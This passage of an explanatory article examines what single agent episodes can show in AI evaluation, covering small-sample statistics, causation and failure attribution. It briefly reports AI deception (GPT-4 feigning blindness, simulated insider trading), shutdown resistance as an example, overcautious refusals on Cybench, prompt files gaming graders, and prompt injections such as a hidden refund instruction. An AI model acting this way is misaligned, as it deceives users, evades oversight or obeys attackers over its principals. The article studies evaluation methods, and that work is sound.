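# Single-case mechanistic reports in AI evaluation: what one explained episode can and cannot show

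## Episodes, causes and claims in AI evaluation

AI evaluation means giving an AI system tasks and recording how it handles them. Most evaluations produce a number, such as the share of tasks the system solved. Some also produce an attempt with a striking outcome and a record clear enough to suggest how that outcome came about. A single-case mechanistic report bases a claim on one such attempt and an account of its mechanism, the chain of steps that led from the cause to the outcome. These reports are hardest to judge when the evaluators ran the task only a few times, because the record of one attempt may look convincing even though there are too few attempts to show that the supposed cause makes any difference on average.

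The systems in question are mostly agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, define an agent as a system that can plan and act in complex environments, with limited human input, to reach a goal. One attempt by an agent at one task, from the first input to the final outcome, is an episode, or run. Inside a run the agent goes round a loop. The language model at its core takes in everything that has happened so far and writes a response, which often contains some reasoning and a request to use a tool such as a command line or a web search. The tool's output joins the model's input, the model writes again, and so on until the agent submits an answer or exhausts its budget. The software that runs this loop, and that gives the model its tools, memory and budget, is the harness. (Many authors, Kirgis and colleagues among them,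 call it a scaffold and keep "harness" for the machinery that hosts the run and grades it, though they grant that the boundary blurs.)

The transcript of an episode records the messages, any reasoning the model wrote out, and the tool calls with their results. Anyone explaining an episode starts from the transcript, but it can have gaps. An agent's instructions come partly from the benchmark (the set of tasks with their solutions), partly from the harness and partly from the company that supplies the model, so even working out what the agent was told can take some effort.

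A success rate, the number of successful runs divided by the total number of runs, can describe very different agents when evaluators pool several tasks. An agent that always solves six tasks out of ten and never solves the other four scores 60%, and so does an agent that solves each of the ten tasks on six attempts in ten. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) treats the inability to do a task as a loss of capability and the inability to do it every time as a loss of reliability. Running a single task many times removes the ambiguity but doesn't explain why the outcome varies between runs.

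### Why repeated runs differ

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely token, so every run should be the same. In practice runs still differ, because rounding in the arithmetic depends on the hardware and on how the machine batches requests. Tools can also add variation, for instance through timing.

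Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between repeated runs. They ran three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, ten times each, over the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair reported faults in real software. Within a single setup, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this spread. Each run's score is an average over 500 tasks, which cancels out much of the random variation that remains in the result of a single task.

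Bjarnason and colleagues also closely followed one task, in which an agent had to add a method to a component of Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for the component, and the other with a plan to check Django's source code. In the first run, the agent then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues interpret this as a small early difference that grew into opposite outcomes. That is plausible, and the transcripts show where the runs diverged, but they cannot establish on their own that the difference at token 94 caused the opposite outcomes, since every later token was open to the same kind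 of variation.

### A note in a file

In an invented example, an agent attempts one hard task twenty times. In ten runs, the harness provides a notes file that the agent can open while it works. The other ten runs use the same setup without the file. The agent solves the task in 3 of the 10 runs with the file and in none of the 10 without it. One of the successful transcripts is unusually clear. The agent gets stuck, opens the file, reads a note that contains the step it was missing, carries out that step and finishes the task.

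An evaluator who writes "notes raise the success rate" is making a claim about what the notes file does over many runs of this agent on this task. "In this run the note produced the success" is a claim about one event. A condition's effect is the difference it makes to a rate, so only the first is a claim about an effect.

Philosophers distinguish type causation, which relates kinds of event, from token causation, which relates particular events. "Drowsy driving causes crashes" is a type claim, and "the drought caused the famine" is a token claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a long disagreement over which is more basic, and some of the cases in it show that either kind of claim can be true without the other. If a golfer's ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole, hitting the tree caused that hole-in-one, but hitting trees does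 not cause holes-in-one in general. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever drunk one and so nobody has died of it.

The note could be a lucky rebound of this sort, a line of text that happened to fit one moment of one run. It could also have produced the success in a less unusual way, even if the file leaves the success rate unchanged. The encyclopedia describes a case in which birth control pills promote thrombosis (blood clots) directly but also prevent pregnancy, which promotes thrombosis too. With the right probabilities the two influences cancel, so the pills have a component effect along one path but no net effect on a woman's risk. A notes file might likewise supply a missing step in some runs, and in others send the agent after a false lead or use up its budget. If these effects cancelled, the claim that the file raises the success rate would be false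 even though the explanation of the one transcript was accurate.

Even if notes do raise the rate, the agent in the explained run might still have found the missing step by itself a few minutes later. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) illustrate this possibility in *The Probability of Causation* with a headache example. In a very large randomised trial, 30% of people recover with aspirin and 12% without it. These figures are all Ann needs to decide whether to take an aspirin for her headache. But once she has taken it and recovered, the trial gives only a range for the probability that the aspirin was the reason.

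Of 100 people like Ann, 30 would recover with aspirin and 12 would recover without it. If all 12 are among the 30, aspirin makes the difference for the other 18, and the chance that it made the difference for Ann is 18 in 30, or 60%. At the other extreme, all 12 would recover only without aspirin, so none of them are among the 30. Aspirin then makes the difference for all 30, and the chance is 100%. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same person both taking and not taking aspirin on the same occasion.

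Suppose the outcome occurs at rate *p₁* with the cause and *p₀* without it. If *p₁* is larger, the chance that the cause made the difference in a given case with both the cause and the outcome is at least 1 − *p₀*/*p₁*. This assumes that cases with and without the cause are otherwise alike, which is easier for an evaluator to arrange than for a doctor, because the evaluator can decide which runs get the file. If the true rates in the notes example were 30% and 10%, the file would account for at least two thirds of the successes with notes. If the true rate without notes were exactly zero, the file would account for all of them, and the rates would establish this without the transcript. But 0 successes in 10 runs do not show that the true rate is zero, and how precisely ten runs can estimate a rate depends on the statistics of small samples.

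Dawid and colleagues add that the range can shrink when an investigator has information about what happens between the cause and the outcome. Transcripts are attractive because they can provide this information. They record when the agent got stuck, the text of the note and what the agent did next, whereas a headache trial records only a pill and a recovery.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

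Claims about AI systems also divide into claims of capability and claims of propensity. A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, though accounts differ on how reliably it must succeed. A propensity is how readily the system does something when it is free to do otherwise. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a UK AI Security Institute critique of research on deceptive AI, illustrates the difference with an agent that faces shutdown. If the agent blocks the shutdown when a researcher instructs it to, it has the capability, even if it never tries this unprompted. Trying to prevent the shutdown without any instruction shows the propensity, even if the attempt fails because the agent cannot produce the right commands.

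A score can easily mix the two up. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give a worked example in which a model did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that in several the agent declined key steps, often as "too dangerous", or stopped halfway. Refusal therefore explained at least part of what looked like a lack of skill. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) makes the same point about persuasion, noting that a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate may do poorly on persuasion tasks. The notes example is about capability, because the agent tries to solve the task in all twenty runs and the doubt is over whether it can, and with what help.

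### Why evaluators report single cases

Money is one reason to study single runs. For their Cybench example, Dubois and colleagues ran each of the 40 exercises ten times with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run, or up to a billion tokens in total. The SWE-Bench-Verified experiment used 25.58 billion tokens over 60,000 runs, about 426,000 per run, and Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that repetition on this scale is a burden for academic groups. An evaluator who can afford only ten long runs has good reason to read them closely. Kirgis and colleagues go further and argue that reading a few transcripts closely yields more information than extra runs would, but they don't measure this. They also report the opposing view that a fixed budget may be better spent on more runs or more tasks. The better choice surely depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make.

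A coding agent may delete a company's database so rarely that no practical number of runs would give a usable estimate of the rate. Kirgis and colleagues use this case to argue that a safety evaluation may need only a few confirmed incidents. The evaluator can check each suspected deletion by hand, so missed deletions are a greater concern than false alarms.

The third reason, which would hold even with unlimited runs, is that we cannot learn from a success rate why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent that repairs a fault may have understood the program, or it may have copied the repair from a later version stored in the project's history. Likewise, an agent may fail because it made a mistake or because the task itself is faulty. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent acts as an airline's customer service desk, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks,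 including reference answers that were inconsistent with the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer and errors in the database. When they removed the faulty tasks, the share of tasks that an agent solved on all of five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 agents. Some rise was expected because they had begun their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so their case rests on the faults themselves, which they checked by hand. More runs of the original benchmark would not have revealed those faults.

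Single cases still have a poor reputation, and Summerfield and colleagues explain why. One of the most widely repeated stories about AI deception comes from the document that OpenAI published with its model GPT-4. The model tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites), and pretended to be blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The prompts and the transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot check what caused the behaviour or tell how much the researcher's hints contributed. Summerfield and colleagues also discuss a study of simulated insider trading, in which the researchers were more careful. They presented their single example as an "existence proof" and declined to draw any conclusion about how likely the behaviour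 was in practice.

Summerfield and colleagues recommend accompanying every such example with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a clear description of the circumstances. Dubois and colleagues likewise hold that reading transcripts is no substitute for systematic statistical analysis, and Kirgis and colleagues, though enthusiastic about transcripts, warn against making causal claims without an experiment. In the notes example, the evaluator has already done much of this. There was an experiment, the circumstances are known, and the counts are 3 out of 10 and 0 out of 10. The transcript is convincing but the counts are small, which leaves the question of what claims the explained episode can support when the rates cannot.

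## When a sample is large enough to resolve an effect

The notes file was followed by three successes in ten runs, compared with none in ten runs without it, but some or all of that difference may be due to luck. To decide whether twenty runs are enough, an evaluator has to choose how often to tolerate a mistake. The false-positive rate is the chance of reporting an effect when there is none, and is conventionally set at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real effect, and the usual target is 80%. Power depends on the size of the effect, so the evaluator also has to choose the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would change a decision. These choices, together with how much outcomes vary, determine how many runs the experiment needs. An effect is statistically resolvable if the experiment has at least that many.

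Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applies this idea to leaderboards, the public tables that rank language models by benchmark score. When two models answer the same questions, the number of questions needed is

*n* = (2.80 × *σ* / *δ*)²

Here *δ* is the difference to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation across questions of the gap between the two models' scores. The constant 2.80 is 1.96 (for a 5% false-positive rate) plus 0.84 (for 80% power). Because *δ* is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many questions.

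Resolving an effect is a stricter standard than statistical significance. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect, and a result is significant at the 5% level when its p-value is below 0.05. A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate. Significance requires an observed difference at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, while resolution requires at least 2.80. On the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the models Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 percentage points. One standard test gives p = 0.049 and another gives 0.054, and the benchmark has only about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size reliably. Kotawala checked 40 comparisons on one leaderboard and found 11 unresolved.

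Kotawala puts the observed gap into the formula. That is reasonable with thousands of questions, but after ten runs the observed gap is a poor estimate of the true gap. Evaluators of agents are safer using the smallest effect of interest, chosen before they start.

### Estimating a rate from a few runs

If every run succeeds independently with the same probability, the number of successes follows the binomial distribution. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval uses this distribution to find the range of success rates that could plausibly have produced an observed count. Its lower end is the rate at which a count this high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which a count this low or lower would be equally rare. Over many experiments, intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

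The chance of one success in one run is the success rate itself, so the 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. An agent that solves a task on its only attempt might solve it every time or once in forty attempts. For ten failures in ten runs, the upper end of the interval is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, or about 31%.

| Successes | Runs | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
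| 1 | 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 30 | 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |

In the notes example, the agent's true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65% with the file and from 0% to 31% without it. A true rate of 20% in both conditions would fit the data.

The quicker methods that evaluators use on large benchmarks don't work on a sample this small. The most common one takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. After ten failures the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, even though ten failures don't prove the task impossible. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing results at random from the sample, has the same defect, because redrawing from ten failures always gives ten failures.

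Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many such methods by simulation on samples of fewer than 100 items. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow almost everywhere, and on paired pass/fail data none reached their nominal coverage even at 100 items. For a single pass rate, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval (11% to 60% for 3 in 10), which is a little narrower than the exact one. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, chooses a method to suit the data and does not report statistics on fewer than 15 items. That cutoff is partly for convenience, and Arawjo describes it as only loosely informed by the simulations. An exact interval is still valid for ten runs, though very wide.

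### Testing the difference between two sets of runs

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the conditions is significant, so comparing them by eye does not settle whether the conditions differ. For small counts, the standard method is Fisher's exact test, which holds the total number of successes fixed and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly.

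In the notes example, three of the twenty runs succeeded, all among the ten runs with the file. If the file made no difference, every set of three runs would be equally likely to be the successful ones. There are 1,140 such sets, and 120 of them fall entirely among the runs with the file, so the probability of this result is 120/1,140, or about 0.105. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, with all three successes among the runs without the file, which doubles the probability to about 0.21. An evaluator who had decided in advance to test only for an improvement could use 0.105, but that is still about twice the usual limit of 0.05.

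With ten runs in each arm (each condition of the experiment) and no successes in one arm, four successes in the other give p = 0.087 and five give p = 0.033. The file would therefore have needed to produce at least five successes to pass the 5% threshold. If the file truly raises the success rate from 0% to 30%, as the experiment appears to show, ten runs had only about a 15% chance of producing enough successes to detect that effect. The experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the file raised the rate from 0% to about 58%.

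Significant results from an experiment this small also exaggerate the effect. If the true rates are 30% and 0%, only an observed gap of at least 50 points is significant, so an evaluator who reports only significant results will always overstate the 30-point effect.

Raising the power to 80% takes 21 runs in each arm if the true rates are 30% with notes and exactly 0% without them. That may be feasible. But if the true rate without notes is 10%, the usual approximation gives about 60 runs in each arm, and Fisher's test, which is conservative with small counts, requires somewhat more. An experiment with ten runs in each arm would detect that difference only about 6% of the time.

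### Ten attempts at a simulated network

Evaluations of expensive tasks often have samples of this size. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish.

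AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The observed success rate had doubled from 30% to 60%, but Fisher's test gives p of about 0.37. If those were the true rates, AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 40 attempts could use 4 billion.

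The newer checkpoint may well still be better. Besides its results on The Last Ones, it finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that range before. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, the comparison is 3 against 0, as in the notes example. An exact test that compares the checkpoints within each range and combines the results would then give p of about 0.07. That is stronger evidence than either range gives alone, but it still misses the conventional 0.05 threshold. AISI also counts the steps completed in each attempt, which is more informative than recording only whether the attempt finished.

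Comparisons between models on this range are just as fragile. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported 2 successes in 10 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one fewer than the first Mythos Preview checkpoint, while AISI's May figure for GPT-5.5 was 3 in 10. With ten attempts, one extra success raises the rate by ten percentage points. A rate also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Epoch AI, a research organisation, attributes part of the disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 to some evaluators having tested the weaker, earlier version.

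### More runs and more tasks

AISI estimates how fast cyber capability is growing from a large collection of narrow tasks rather than from its ranges, because it has only two ranges. It computes error bars by repeatedly resampling both the tasks and the runs, so they account for chance in which tasks the collection contains as well as chance within each run. More runs would reduce only the uncertainty from chance within runs.

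Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave an early and influential account of this distinction for language models. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A model's score on one question then has two parts, its average score on that question and the random variation around that average. If the benchmark has *n* questions and the model answers each one *K* times, the variance of the overall score is

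(*V*between + *V*within / *K*) / *n*

*V*between measures how much average scores differ from question to question, and *V*within measures how much repeated answers to the same question differ. Repeating questions reduces only the *V*within part of the variance, while adding questions reduces both parts. In Miller's worked example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third and answering four times cuts it by half. No amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds.

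The notes experiment has one task, so *n* is 1. A thousand more runs would give a very good estimate of how this file affects this agent on this task, but they wouldn't show whether notes help on other tasks, because the experiment contains no variation between tasks. An evaluator who wants to make the broader claim should test more tasks, even if that means fewer runs of each.

A related mistake is to pool runs from several tasks and treat them all as independent. Runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so an extra run of the same task adds less information than a run of a new one. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ten runs of each of ten tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the hundred runs give as much information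 as about 18 independent runs (100 / 5.5).

Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Clustering can also leave a benchmark with too few questions to resolve a gap between two models. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 exam-style questions, the models ranked fourth and fifth in Kotawala's data were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to resolve that gap. But most of the gap came from particular subjects, and when Kotawala grouped the questions by subject, the number needed rose to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

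Pairing works in the evaluator's favour. If two systems attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task, which removes the variation that comes from some tasks being hard for both. Kotawala found that an unpaired formula typically asked for about twice as many questions as a paired test on the same data. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, although the sample-size formula in Miller's article already assumes pairing.)

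Pairing cannot help with twenty runs of one task, because no run with the notes file corresponds to a specific run without it. The evaluator could instead have run ten different tasks, each once with notes and once without. Only the tasks with different outcomes in the two conditions would count. If three tasks were solved only with notes and none only without, the p-value would be 0.25, the chance of three coin tosses all landing the same way. With six such tasks instead of three, it would be 0.03.

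Miller also recommended reporting standard errors and calculating in advance whether an evaluation is large enough for its purpose. Neither practice has become routine. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

### How much agents vary in practice

Calculating a sample size in advance requires an estimate of how noisy the agent is, and several groups have now measured this. Using the SWE-Bench-Verified experiment, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that at the median level of noise, each agent needs about 9 full passes through the 500 tasks to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Detecting a 10-point improvement usually takes only one pass. These figures treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so they apply to differences on this benchmark and do not account for the choice of tasks.

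The effect of temperature was easy to resolve in the same data. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0, a drop of about a third. Each figure varied by about one point from pass to pass. Miller had warned evaluators not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the system under test.

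In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated a single task many times, which makes their study closer to the notes example. The agent receives a working program that predicts flight delays and tries to improve it. The researchers then score the new program on a million flights the agent has never seen. The score is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The researchers ran each of the six pairings of three harnesses and two models 52 times.

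The average scores of the six pairings spanned 0.0095. Identical runs of a single pairing had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, so chance variation between runs was larger than the differences between pairings. When the researchers compared two harnesses on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. They estimate that it would take about 20 runs of each pairing to resolve the widest gap between any two pairings, and about 66 to resolve the widest gap between two harnesses on the same model. Equivalent estimates for two other models were 39 and 113. All of these estimates are probably too low for planning, because the researchers chose the widest gaps after seeing the data.

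The experiment was still large enough to detect some differences. Switching to a larger model from the same family raised the average score by 0.0091, which is 7.1 standard errors from zero. Yet a team that ran each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time. These scores are continuous, and a pass/fail record usually gives less information per run.

A notes file adds another source of variation if an agent wrote the notes. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied methods that improve an agent by repeatedly rewriting its prompts, stored skills or memories and keeping the versions that score best. The same method produces a different file each time it runs, and some files are better than others. They therefore separate evaluation noise, which is the variation between runs with the same file, from the variation in quality between files. To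 test whether one file helps, an evaluator has to account only for evaluation noise. To make a claim about the method, the evaluator has to account for both, and ten runs with a single file count as one sample of the method.

In nine papers on such methods, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Resolving that margin would take about 5 independent runs of each method on the least noisy of four benchmarks, 10 and 19 on the next two, and 23 on Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line. A quarter of the published margins were 1.2 points or smaller, and resolving a 1.2-point margin on Terminal-Bench would take 181 runs of each method. Only 6 of the 171 published results were averages over more than one run. Zeng and colleagues calculate that comparing four methods on Terminal-Bench with one run each would identify the best one 33% of the time, compared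 with 25% for a random guess.

The researchers also examined gains that were large enough to resolve. Many of these came from an instruction in the improved file that exploited a quirk of the grading, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After the researchers repaired the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. More runs would have confirmed the original gains without exposing the problem, which someone found only by reading the files.

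### What an unresolved effect leaves open

An effect may be large even when the sample is too small to resolve it. In the notes example, the observed difference is 30 points, and a standard 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −4 to +60. The data are consistent with the file having no effect, but also with it turning a task the agent never solves into one it solves more than half the time. Kotawala likewise notes that an unresolved gap on a leaderboard does not mean the two models are equally good.

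A p-value alone cannot distinguish a small effect from a small sample. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also counted how often each model produced a usable program that followed the rules of the task. The larger model failed in 12 of 156 runs and the smaller one in 6 of 156. Fisher's test gives p = 0.22, almost the same as in the notes example. But with 156 runs of each model, the 95% interval for the difference in failure rates is about −1 to +9 points, so the data rule out a large difference in reliability. The notes experiment rules out very little, and calling both results "not significant" would hide this contrast.

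More runs would narrow the interval for the notes file, and so might a more detailed measure than success or failure.

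## How the cause of a single episode is identified

Twenty runs are too few to show whether the notes file helps on average, but the evaluator still has a transcript in which the agent read a note and then solved the task. The strength of the evidence that the note produced this success depends on how the evaluator investigates the episode. Reading the transcript is quick but gives the weakest evidence, and the agent's own explanation adds little. Rerunning the episode from just before the agent opened the file, with the note hidden, directly tests whether the note mattered. An evaluator with access to the model's internals can also alter its internal activity, which may reveal how the model used the note, though the results are easy to misread.

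### Reading the transcript

The transcript in the notes example shows that the agent read the note before it took the missing step, so the note could have supplied that step. But the transcript also fits other explanations. The agent may have been about to try the step anyway, or an earlier error message may have pointed to it. The agent may also have read the same note in several of the seven failed runs with the file, in which case something else must explain why some runs succeeded and others failed.

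Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript cannot show whether something caused the outcome or merely accompanied it. They point to MAST, a list of 14 types of agent failure that researchers compiled from 150 transcripts. The same researchers report that one category, failures to check the work, is also frequent in successful runs.

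Their own attempt to learn causes from transcripts ran into the same problem. They used 24,000 transcripts from ActBench, an agent-safety benchmark that plants harmful instructions in material the agent will read. Among the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% reached the agent through the response of a service it had called, and the rest through local sources such as files or stored memory. This does not show that service responses are more dangerous, because 84.6% of the classified tasks delivered the attack that way. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it was meant to cause, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference between the routes.

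Long failures are also hard to diagnose because an early mistake can lead to others. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this downstream contamination. In one of its examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and spends the later steps on failed attempts to recover. Those steps look worse than the click that led to them, so a reader who searches for the most obvious mistake will place the cause too late.

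### How accurately models find the decisive step

The Who&When benchmark tests whether a language model can find the decisive error in a failed run by reading the transcript. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Human annotators marked the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and the model tries to name the same step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the best accuracy as about 14%.

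The 14% figure is out of date. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked recent models directly. Claude Opus 5 found the marked step in 50.8% of 63 shorter runs by automatically generated teams and in 35.7% of 28 longer runs by hand-built teams. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.8% and 25.0%. Opus 5's score on the longer runs represents only 10 successes, with an exact 95% interval from 19% to 56%. Both models clearly beat 14% on the shorter runs, but the samples are too small to rank the newest models.

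Better methods also find the marked step more often, though the best of these still misses it about half the time. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces suspected errors along those links. Its best configuration found the marked step in 52.7% of all 184 runs, compared with 17.9% when the same underlying model was simply given the whole transcript and asked for the step. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues scored each step from the internal activity of a small open model, and found the marked step in 47.6% of the shorter runs and 34.5% of the longer ones.

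Some of those misses may be errors in the benchmark's annotations. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of its cases in *DoVer* and considered the marked step uncertain in 14. In 7 of those 14, they could find no clear error at that step. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators in 53% of the certain cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. The annotators had also worked from transcripts. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* that annotators cannot look up the correct action for a step or rerun the episode with it. Accuracy on Who&When therefore measures agreement between two readers of a transcript, and neither has tested whether the correction would have worked.

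A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, avoids this by creating the errors itself. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen point, inserts an error there and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the same data, the benchmark keeps only the errors that turned a success into a failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. On 300 of them, Deng and colleagues' method found the right step 80.3% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the same model without the method. Cleaner labels probably explain part of the jump from 17.9%. But inserted errors may also be easier to spot than errors the agent makes itself, and these results cannot separate the two explanations.

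A reader can also give a plausible explanation that is wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system in which a model decides whether the agent or a faulty task caused a failure. The weaker models blamed the task too often and wrote plausible defences of the agent. The best configuration could run code and tests in an isolated environment, and it came close to the level of agreement between human annotators. Running code did not help every model equally, but it let the judging model check a suspicion instead of just arguing for it.

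In the notes example, the evaluator can get from the transcript a precise hypothesis and the exact point in the run at which to test it. The transcript must be complete and genuine, and the evaluator should not assume that it is if the agent could write to its own logs.

### The model's own explanation

An agent often writes down its reasons for an action, and an evaluator can also ask for them afterwards. Both explanations are text from the same model, and either may leave out a cause that made a large difference.

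*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) showed that a model's explanation of its answer can omit a known cause of that answer. Three small language models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions twice, once as written and once with an added sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The added sentence made the models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then asked each model to explain its choice. Where the models had followed the supposed expert, their explanations gave the expert's choice as a reason in 1.8%, 0.5% and 3.1% of cases.

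The models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and they wrote these short explanations after the answer was fixed. An agent's working notes are different, because each line becomes part of the input for the next step and can affect what the agent does. But Eftekharizadeh cites earlier studies that found similar omissions in reasoning that models wrote before they answered, including models trained to reason at length.

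A model may use information without mentioning it, so an omission does not show that the model ignored the cause. If the agent in the notes example writes "the notes file gives the missing step", the note has probably reached its reasoning, but the statement is not evidence of what the agent would have done without the file.

### Changing one thing and running again

An executed counterfactual produces that missing run. The evaluator restores the episode to a recorded point, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. In the notes example, the evaluator would go back to the moment before the agent opened the file, hide the note and see whether the agent still solved the task.

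Ma and colleagues automated a version of this for failed runs. Their system, DoVer, splits a transcript wherever the agents made a new plan, and a language model proposes a faulty step in each part. The system turns each proposal into an edited plan or instruction, keeps everything before that step and runs the agents forward from the edit. If the run now succeeds, the result supports the hypothesis. If the agents carry out the edit faithfully and still fail, the hypothesis is wrong. On two sets of tasks, the edits turned 18% and 28% of failed attempts into successes. The reruns clearly supported or refuted between 30% and 60% of the hypotheses and left the rest undecided.

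A successful repair may not identify the original cause. A clearer instruction may help an agent succeed even if the original wording did not cause the failure. An agent that sometimes succeeds might also have succeeded on the second attempt with no edit, so the evaluator needs reruns without the edit for comparison.

### How Causal Agent Replay works

Shah's Causal Agent Replay deals with chance by continuing the run many times from each step. It represents a run as a structural causal model, a set of variables and the process that produces each one from earlier ones. At step *k* the agent is in a state *s*ₖ, which contains its instructions, tool descriptions and all messages so far. The language model draws an action *a*ₖ at random, with probabilities that depend on this state. The environment returns a result *o*ₖ, which becomes part of the next state. At the end, a scoring rule gives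 the run an outcome *y* between 0 and 1.

An intervention replaces one variable and lets everything after it follow as usual. Shah's software can force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history or switch to another model from step *k* onwards. It can also redraw the action at step *k* by sampling again from the same model in the same state, which changes only the randomness in that action and in what follows. The software repeats the continuation *K* times to get a distribution of outcomes to compare with the recorded outcome, and it puts confidence intervals on the outcome rate and on the difference.

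Shah illustrates the method with a customer service agent. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The harmful action is issuing the refund, but the agent made that decision at an earlier step.

Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that an agent in this position would decide to refund 40% of the time, and that everything after the decision follows automatically. Redrawing each step would give these results:

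| Step redrawn | Runs ending in a refund | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% | −60 points |
| Decide what to do | 40% | −60 points |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

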